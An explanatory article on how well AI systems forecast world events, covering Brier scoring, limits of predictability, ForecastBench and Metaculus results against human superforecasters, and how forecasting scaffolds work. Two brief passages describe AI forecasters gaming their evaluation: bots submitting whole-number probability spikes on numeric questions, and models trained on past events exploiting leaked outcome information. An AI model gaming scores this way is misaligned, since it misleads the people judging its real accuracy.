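# Superhuman forecasting by AI: long chains of predictions and the limits set by data

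## What a forecast is and what can limit it

A forecast states how likely a future event is, in a form that others can check once the outcome is known. In recent years researchers have asked large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to forecast elections, wars, court cases and prices. The best systems now do about as well as the best people. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and leading AI models had probably matched them by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

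Opinions differ on whether an AI much more capable than any person could go further and foresee events step by step, in detail and far ahead, or would soon run out of information. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. Daniel Reeves argued in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather.

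The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case of forecasting in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and that could analyse all of it. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain" (quoted in Yan and Rahal, 2025, *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*). It had both complete data and unlimited power to reason. Progress in AI supplies more of the reasoning, but much of the disagreement about superhuman forecasting is about whether it also supplies the data.

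### One event, a chain of events, all possible futures

The simplest forecast gives one probability to one event, such as a 35% chance that the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked AI systems this question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*.

A forecast chain is a series of predictions in which each step assumes that the earlier ones came true. For example, a chain might predict that growth will exceed 0.6%, that the Bank of England will then hold interest rates, and that the pound will then rise. Each step can look likely while the whole chain is unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. A full distribution gives a probability to every possible future, including those in which the first step fails. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible futures.

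Events also depend on one another, so a forecaster can't build the distribution from separate forecasts alone. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests this by pairing questions and asking for the probability of each of the four combinations of yes and no. A record high for the American stock market has little to do with Spain winning the World Cup, but it is clearly related to an American recession. Multiplying the probabilities of a record high and a recession would give a badly wrong joint probability (the chance that both happen).

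"Predicting the future in detail" can mean naming the path events will take and being nearly sure of it. It can also mean accurately estimating the probability of each possible path, which a forecaster may do very well even when no single path is likely.

### Scoring a forecast

An event that had a 70% forecast and failed to happen proves nothing by itself. Researchers judge forecasters over many questions, usually with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between them over N questions:

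Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here it is on three invented questions.

| Question | Forecast (p) | Outcome (y) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bill pass? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Will the home team win? | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Will it rain on Sunday? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, nearly all of it from the football match, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the forecaster in the table did somewhat better than someone who always answers 50%.

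Honest forecasts do best under this rule. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when p equals q, and the second does not depend on the forecast. For events with a true chance of 70%, the best possible forecaster averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% averages 0.25, the same as one who says 50%.

The rule barely penalizes large relative errors on rare events. If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high but adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score.

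A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Wang and colleagues check this by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with the share of its events that happened.

A calibrated forecaster can still know almost nothing beyond the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. Suppose that it rains in London on 40% of days. A forecaster who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster looks at the radar and says 70% on half of the days and 10% on the other half. It rains on 70% of the first group of days and 10% of the second, so this forecaster is also calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.15.

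Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, and also compared it to London rain. They ran four AI agents, which search and read documents before answering, on about 1,400 questions. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best calibration of the four but the worst Brier score, 0.165 against 0.131 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their breakdown of the scores implies that giving every question the overall base rate would have scored about 0.20, so Grok improved on that by only about half as much as Opus.

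Base rates are still a sensible place to start, but they can become unreliable when the process behind them changes. Human experts who reviewed the Opus agent's worst forecasts for Liptay and colleagues found that the agent sometimes kept using a base rate after events had disrupted the process that produced it.

### What the forecaster could have known

The information set is everything the forecaster has been able to observe by the time of the forecast. It can leave out things that have already happened. For example, Wang and colleagues asked their UK growth question as of July 1, 2026. The quarter had ended the day before, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until August 13, so the estimate was not in the information set.

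A prediction market combines many people's information. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 costs 63 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 63%.

In pastcasting, researchers test a forecaster on past events and limit its information set by hiding everything published after the forecast date. *Introducing Pastcasting* presented a website where people practise pastcasting with a filtered search engine, and Liptay and colleagues did the same for AI with a frozen store of about 15 million documents. Later information is hard to hide. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020. Pages about American electoral politics came up near the top, even though the events that created this association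 took place in January 2021. A leak like this enlarges the information set without anyone noticing, so the forecaster gets credit for insight it did not have.

### Learning error and irreducible error

How information caps accuracy is clearest in Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They call people "observationally identical" if every recorded fact about them is the same. A forecaster has no grounds for treating two such people differently, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average outcome of everyone who shares those facts. The error of any forecaster then splits exactly in two:

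expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of actual outcomes around the true average. Learning error is the squared gap between the forecaster's prediction and that average.

Suppose two cases look identical in the data, but one ends at 1 and the other at 3. The best prediction for both is 2, which misses each by 1, so even the best forecaster has a squared error of 1. A weaker forecaster who predicts 2.5 for both has squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Of that average, 1 is irreducible and 0.25 is learning error. If someone then measures another feature that distinguishes the two cases, a forecaster who has learned what the feature means predicts 1 and 3 with no error.

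The expected Brier score is also the sum of an irreducible error, q(1 − q), and a learning error, (p − q)², where p is the forecast probability and q is the chance of the event given the information set.

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given information set, as Yan and Rahal emphasize. One extra measurement can remove it, so an outcome that nobody can predict from today's data may become easy to predict once new data are available.

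A cleverer forecaster with the same information can reduce only the learning error. To reduce the rest, it needs more information, which an able AI might also be good at getting, by finding documents that others missed or working out what to measure. Wang and colleagues gave eight models the same 287 questions with and without search tools, and searching improved the accuracy of all eight. Models that read more pages gained more, while their accuracy without tools made little difference to the gain. Eight models are a small sample, but the result is consistent with this split between learning error and error from missing information.

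However, each added feature multiplies the number of distinct kinds of case, which leaves fewer past examples of each kind to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding features reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, whereas adding cases reduces only learning error.

### Missing data, and events that no measurement would settle

Some supposedly irreducible error comes from lacking data that could have been collected. Statisticians use the term "aleatoric uncertainty" for the randomness that remains after a model has learned everything it can from the recorded features, and they often treat it as irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine classification, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it.

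The new data must be of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction that amounts to the following. A hidden coin lies heads or tails. Machine A tosses a fair coin each time and shows the result, while machine B always shows the face of the hidden coin. The forecaster has to predict what machine B will show but has records only from machine A. Even a billion of those records leave the forecast at 50%, whereas a single result from machine B makes the forecast certain. An AI that has read nearly everything ever published may be in the same position on a question that depends on what a president has privately decided.

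Other events would remain uncertain after any feasible measurement. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Observations and the laws of motion give the date of the comet's return, but even a perfect forecaster can give only a probability for the die. Certain quantum events are unpredictable in principle, as Astral Codex Ten observes. Much more often, the obstacle is practical. A fatal accident two years from now may follow from the present position of every atom, as Laplace supposed, but no instrument will record those positions, so a forecaster has to treat the accident much like the die.

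Telling missing data from chance is difficult in practice. Martin and colleagues cite a model of how widely posts spread on Twitter. On average its predictions matched the outcomes almost perfectly, yet it explained only about a third of the variance between individual posts. They took this as a sign that some of the spread is inherently random, but missing data could produce the same pattern. In the two-case example, a prediction of 2 is also exactly right on average, and a single measurement still removes all the error. Good calibration is evidence against some kinds of learning error, but it doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from chance or from something nobody recorded.

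Liptay and colleagues had the same difficulty with single questions. They ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them, none of the runs gave a forecast on the correct side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether the documents lacked the deciding fact, the agent reasoned badly, or the forecast was excellent and the unlikely outcome happened. An event correctly forecast at 20% should still happen one time in five.

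*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of research on the limits of prediction, explains that a reliable estimate of the ceiling on accuracy would show researchers how much room for improvement remains. Yan and Rahal answer that nobody can know when forecasts have reached the ceiling, because nobody can list the measurements that future technology will allow. They seem right about forecasts of politics or a person's life. Estimates of a ceiling deserve more trust when researchers know the rules of the system, as they do in a simulation they wrote.

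### Why the horizon matters

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the outcome it concerns. A longer horizon leaves more room for events that nobody could have observed at the start, so, in an example from Yan and Rahal, someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections away. Small errors in measuring the present also have longer to grow, in some systems exponentially. Predictability also depends on the subject. Astronomers can time a comet's return decades ahead, but nobody can reliably call a fair die a second before the throw. To separate the effect of time from the effect of subject, Karger and colleagues ask many of their questions at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, changing only the date. People also have to wait longest to learn from the longest forecasts, since a ten-year forecast made in 2026 is scored in 2036.

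## Forecasting tournaments: AI systems against the best human forecasters

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about events a few weeks or months away, so that the organisers can score an AI system before it is out of date. The main comparisons with expert humans are ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the contests between AI bots and professional forecasters run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In both, the experts were ahead in 2025, but the best AI systems were about level with them by the middle of 2026.

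### ForecastBench and its human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench has two kinds of yes-or-no question. A program writes the "dataset questions" by filling in templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages. The "market questions", such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. Market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while looking up figures and base rates, which language models do very well, helps more with dataset questions.

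In the institute's July 2026 comparison, the best AI system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also came close to the superforecasters. For each system, the institute assumed it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that two forecasters differ. The tests therefore found no clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't rule one out.

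AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions, and Cassi's system had become the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute still described its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The human side of the comparison is much older. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that 39 superforecasters had made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had known outcomes. The AI systems answered later questions, as many as 3,076 of them, and none of these overlapped with the human set. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On market questions it uses the market's own accuracy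 as the measure:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score was therefore −0.0173, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Cassi's adjusted score was slightly better, at −0.0220. But with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, which is too wide to show which of the two is more accurate.

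The adjustment also assumes that the market is equally hard to beat in every round. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' mix of easy and hard questions had helped or hurt them, and found that correcting for it barely changed their score. That check doesn't rule out that prediction markets became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, in which case the humans' earlier margin over the market would overstate how good they are.

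The public leaderboard converts these scores to a "Brier Index", on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, and Dominus traced their fall to the conversion formula, which includes the average difficulty of all market questions. That average had risen. But the rise lowers every entry's index, so it can't explain why Cassi overtook them.

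Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI, but its objections still deserve an answer. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single period, made by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that AI developers get multiple attempts. With hundreds of entries, the top one has probably had some luck.

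The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out, the benchmark favoured the humans by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one member. This objection applies less to the current leaders, since Cassi's system also combines forecasts from several models.

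### A team contest and an open cup

Metaculus recruits human forecasters every season, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals with excellent records on the site ("Pros") forecast 99 questions in early 2026. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, then combined each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

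The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bot team gave it probability b and the Pros gave it probability h, then

score = 100 × ln(b / h)

Suppose the bots say 60%, the Pros say 75%, and the event happens. The bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a positive score means that the bots did better. These are the averages so far:

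| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a period for which the series has no scores. The small change since then could easily be due to chance. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, because the 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

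Individual Pros still have an edge over the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Wilson reported that four of the ten did so in summer and that Pros took six of the top ten places.

In September 2026, the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, for the first time. A few weeks earlier, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) showed a bot called laertes leading the summer Cup, with AI systems in five of the top ten places.

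An AI can win an open cup while the bots narrowly lose the team contest, because a cup ranks individuals and a team contest compares pooled forecasts. When ten people pool their forecasts, many of their mistakes cancel, so a bot that is more accurate than each of them can still lose to the group. Luck also plays a bigger part in a cup, because the winner has the best score among many entrants, while the team contest compares only two averages.

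Most people who enter a forecasting cup answer only some of the questions, whereas a bot can answer all of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this affects rankings. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd among them too, which is below the middle.

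De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls the Cup successes "exhibition results". *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) relies on ForecastBench and the Cup for its claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The team contest supports the claim that they equal it, at least on short-range questions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can clearly beat a team of the best human forecasters.

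### Do the AI systems copy market prices?

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a forecaster could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It complains that nobody has checked whether today's leading systems do the same.

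It also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its written explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, by Good Judgment's account, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a single decision is weak evidence. Raising a forecast from 93% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.005.

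Dominus tested the objection on 423,396 market forecasts by calculating the score a forecaster would get by submitting the given price unchanged. In August 2026 this score, the "copier line", was 70.9 on the Brier Index.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone repeating the price | 70.9 |
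| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they still did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were reliably worse than the price. None was reliably better after correcting for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few entries out of that many will look good by luck.

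Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when tested alone, with a p-value of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because other people had singled out both before the analysis began. This argument is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it already ranked first.

The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is sensible, since it is part of the available information. A forecast close to the price also doesn't prove copying, because about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those.

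A better test is to combine an AI forecast with the market price and see whether accuracy improves. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, using 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. The system could not have been merely copying the price, because averaging the price with a copy of itself would leave it unchanged.

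The copying objection therefore holds for most ForecastBench entries, so a high score on market questions is a poor measure of independent judgment. The objection is much weaker for the best systems. The Metaculus team contest gives further reason to doubt it, because the bots there matched Pros whose forecasts they could not see, though they may have found market prices for similar events elsewhere.

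### What the tournaments leave out

Both tournaments mostly test near-term forecasts. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes some questions that resolve up to ten years ahead, but it can score only those whose resolution date has arrived, and a new system joins its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. The finding that AI systems match superforecasters therefore applies mainly to forecasts weeks or months ahead, and evidence about forecasts years or decades ahead has to come from other sources.

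Good Judgment also objects to the subjects of the questions. It argues that sports databases and climate records settle questions like the one about Messi and Ronaldo, while decision-makers more often ask about new situations with little data. Alur and colleagues make a similar complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. The objection is fair as a point about usefulness, but only partly convincing as an explanation of the AI systems' success, since a database of past goals doesn't contain future ones. Metaculus also asked a question that depended on what a government would do, whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 (it was).

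ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, although the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add "quantile" questions in autumn 2026. Forecasters answer these with a range of possible values, such as the figure that inflation has a 90% chance of staying below. On Metaculus, 31% of the questions in spring were numeric and 13% were multiple choice. The bot team beat the Pros on numeric questions, with a score of 3.47, but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02). There were only nine multiple-choice questions and a few dozen numeric ones, so the pattern may not last.

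Bots can also gain a few points on numeric questions without any foresight. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can submit a distribution with spikes that put all its probability on whole numbers, which a person drawing a curve on the website can't do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the trick.

### How a forecasting system works

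One of Metaculus's spring questions was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. A language model asked this directly would answer from its training data, which might be a year old. The leading systems put the model inside a larger program, often called a scaffold, that takes it through several steps.

Cassi's program first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the OpenAI question, these might include whether the company had hired banks, how long other firms took to file after doing so, and whether a confidential filing would count. The program then retrieves documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. In the Bridgewater system, each agent chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one. GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring bot tournament, runs several news and search services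 at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

Next, the model turns the evidence into a probability. The instructions for this can be short, such as the prompt of about 30 lines that Metaculus gives its own bots. It asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combined answer.

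Repetition helps because single runs are erratic. Alur and colleagues found that a run may miss a key document, fix on the wrong base rate or simply produce an odd answer. Averaging removes errors that differ from run to run, but it can't remove errors that all the runs share. If each of n forecasts has errors of variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r, then the average has error variance

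v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of a single forecast's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. More runs won't supply a fact that every run lacks. Adding weaker forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. In summer 2026 the ten best Metaculus bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

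A system can also use another model to review the separate forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had a model read them all and produce a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a simple average. They got better results from a "supervisor" that finds where the forecasts disagree and runs new searches to resolve the disagreements. For example, if the forecasts differed on whether OpenAI had already hired banks, the supervisor would search for the answer.

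The last step is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by answering 60% when the true chance is about 85%. Their remedy, Platt scaling, adjusts probabilities along an S-shaped curve. A simple version replaces each probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where developers choose the number a from past results. With a = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 80% becomes 94%, and 20% becomes 6%. A forecast of 50% stays where it is, because recalibration corrects a habit of the forecaster and adds no information about the event. If the original forecasts were already confident enough, it makes them worse. Bot developers who answered Metaculus's survey disagreed about whether it is worth doing.

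Scaffolds now matter more than they used to. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot ranked second among all bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

Developers can also train the model on questions whose outcomes are known. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many forecasts, receives a reward based on their accuracy, and becomes more likely to reason in the ways that earned high rewards. The Brier score works well as the basis for the reward because it favors honest probabilities. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reported that one of the company's small models had come within the superforecasters' range on ForecastBench. Three entries from Torchcast, which combines its own trained models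 with commercial ones, led the preliminary leaderboard in July.

Dan Schwarz is chief executive of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he called forecasting a "completely renewable" source of hard questions with correct answers, since anyone can write a question and wait for the outcome. Waiting is slow, so developers also train models to forecast past events, a method called pastcasting, but a model can learn to exploit any leaked information about the outcomes. Training on the past may also prepare a model poorly for a very different future. Schwarz knows a leading human forecaster who expects to lose to AI on ordinary near-term questions but to win if AI transforms the world.

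### How much depends on facts about the present

Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is "just doing good research and reasoning on verifiable things about the present". When FutureSearch built its first forecaster in 2023, the system often had basic facts wrong about subjects such as the war in Ukraine, and no later step could correct the forecast. His figure is a practitioner's guess about effort, and it doesn't imply that research accounts for 80% of the differences in accuracy. The 80% also includes more than looking up facts. It covers reasoning about politicians' motives, which Schwarz says models still miss, for instance when a president needs a bill to pass in order to save face at a conference.

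Studies that change the information but keep the forecaster the same give a better measure of what information is worth. Wang and colleagues found that search tools improved all eight models they compared, which supports Schwarz. Alur and colleagues also report that forecast quality is closely related to search quality. Dominus provides a third comparison, between prices from the same markets ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The earlier price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the day forecasts were due had a score of 0.0767, so ten more days of news and trading cut the error by about 9%.

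The baseline models' jump from 51.5 to 68.1 when they received the market price is much larger, but it is a poor test of Schwarz's claim because a price is other people's forecast and reflects their judgment as well as their facts.

Metaculus's results are less favourable to Schwarz. In spring 2026 it ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, including one bot that did no research. The best two arrangements scored 3.47 and 3.23, with wide margins of error. AskNews, the news service that scored 3.23, was clearly better than only three of the others, and the bot without research was not one of them. Either the search added little or a few hundred questions were too few to show the benefit. DeepSeek-R1 was also an old model by then and may have made poor use of what it found. Schwarz says more research began to reliably improve models' answers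 in early 2026, with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Reasoning made a clearer difference in the same tournament. Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.56 to 11.32 with the same prompt and news service. The extra reasoning therefore reduced learning error. Search clearly matters, but these results don't support attributing as much as 80% of accuracy to it.

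How much search helps also depends on where the missing fact is. Some facts are public but hard to reach. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels, which few human forecasters would have time to do. Agents still fail on some web pages that people can read, but better software should fix that. Other facts have to be pieced together from many sources. In 2024 no public report showed how OpenAI's revenue was split between consumers and businesses, so FutureSearch estimated the split from dozens of leaks, rumours and scattered figures.

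The date of OpenAI's stock market filing is a harder case because it may have depended on what the company's executives had agreed in private. If they had not yet decided, there was no date to find, and the best available forecast was a probability.

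## Sports, films and world events: how much accuracy is left to gain

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, but that doesn't show how much more accurate they can become. If the best people already make nearly full use of the available information, even a far more intelligent AI could do only slightly better. Much of the recent argument about this goes back to a study of American sports and films.

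### Betting markets against very simple models

By 2010 many researchers wanted businesses and governments to use prediction markets. They had good evidence that markets usually beat polls and experts, but few had asked by how much. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured the gap on more than 7,000 professional American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. The researchers chose these events because they happen often and have large, mature markets. Gamblers in Nevada, for example, bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

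Their crudest football forecast gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, whoever was playing, because home teams had won 58% of games over 31 years. A slightly better model added the teams' recent records:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (H − A)/2

Here H is the share of its last 16 games that the home team won, and A is the same share for the away team. If the home team won 12 of its 16 and the away team won 8, the model gives the home team about a 70% chance of winning. It uses no other information about the game, such as injuries or the weather.

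Goel and colleagues converted these probabilities into forecasts of the final points difference. They then calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome.

| Football forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Same home advantage in every game | 14.5 |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 |
| Average of entrants in an online forecasting contest | 13.4 |
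| Betting markets | 13.3 |

The markets' error was only 3% smaller than that of the simple model with team records and 1% smaller than that of the contest entrants. Baseball has far more detailed statistics, but its market and simple model had the same error to two decimal places.

For films, the crudest forecast was that every film would take $8.1 million. A better model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale because film takings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. The error was 1.90 for the crudest forecast, 0.69 for the model and 0.65 for the market, so the market's error was 6% smaller than the model's. The crudest forecast was typically off by a factor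 of about 6.7, the model by about 2.0 and the market by about 1.9.

For both films and football, a few simple facts accounted for most of the improvement over the crudest forecast, but a much larger share of the error remained in football. Data on screens and searches removed 87% of the squared error of the crudest film forecast, and the market removed less than another 2%. In football, team records removed 11% and the market another 5%, so about 84% remained even in the best forecast.

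Goel and colleagues checked whether the markets were making obvious mistakes. They built a model that could correct the football market's forecast according to which teams were playing, and the error stayed at 13.3 points. The market therefore had no consistent bias for or against particular teams. This check would not find subtler patterns that everyone had missed. Forecasters who all lack the same fact will have similar scores, even if they are all far from the best possible forecast.

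Daniel Reeves, one of the study's four authors, draws a stronger conclusion from it. He argues in AGI Friday that a game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and that a forecaster gains a little accuracy by considering home advantage and the "barest sliver" more by studying the star players' social media posts. He says even a superintelligence could do little better than giving the favourite a 60% chance. Reeves thinks most things people want to predict are like this, so he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best people. In a footnote he limits the claim to the next couple of years and allows that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence".

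His co-author Sharad Goel was more cautious. In *Prediction Without Markets*, a blog post with the same title as the study, Goel (2010) accepted that markets might have a larger advantage on other subjects, or that small differences might sometimes matter.

### Is sport a good guide to world events?

In a reply to Reeves on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, Scott Alexander argued that leagues arrange sport to be uncertain, whereas nobody organises wars or elections to keep the two sides equal. Salary caps and drafts spread talent evenly, and the rules give both sides the same number of players on a symmetrical field. Nobody would watch "heightball", an imaginary sport in which the tallest athlete wins, because anyone could forecast the result.

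Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and recalculated the errors for games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9. The crudest forecast's error rose to 15.1 points, while the model with team records had an error of 13.5 and the Las Vegas market 13.2. The market's advantage over the model was still small. This is some evidence against Alexander's explanation, but it is limited because these teams were also subject to the salary cap.

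The film results are harder for Alexander to dismiss, because nobody designs films to have unpredictable takings. He answers that the number of screens already separates a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster, so the market is left with the differences that are harder to predict. He makes a similar point about football. Knowing the teams' records improved the crudest forecast by 0.8 points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as the records did, which sounds more impressive than 3%.

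He also compares football with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus. The football markets' probabilities had a root mean squared error of 0.46, which squares to a Brier score of about 0.21. This is an improvement of 0.04 on always answering 50%. Alexander puts the improvement by Metaculus's professional forecasters at 0.13, about three times as much.

This shows that world events are easier to forecast than football games, and that a ceiling measured in football doesn't apply to them. It doesn't show that forecasts of world events can still become much more accurate. Part of the 0.13 comes from questions with obvious answers, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. The professionals also have less error left to remove, since an improvement of 0.13 leaves a Brier score of about 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the football markets.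 The comparison doesn't show how much of that 0.12 is irreducible.

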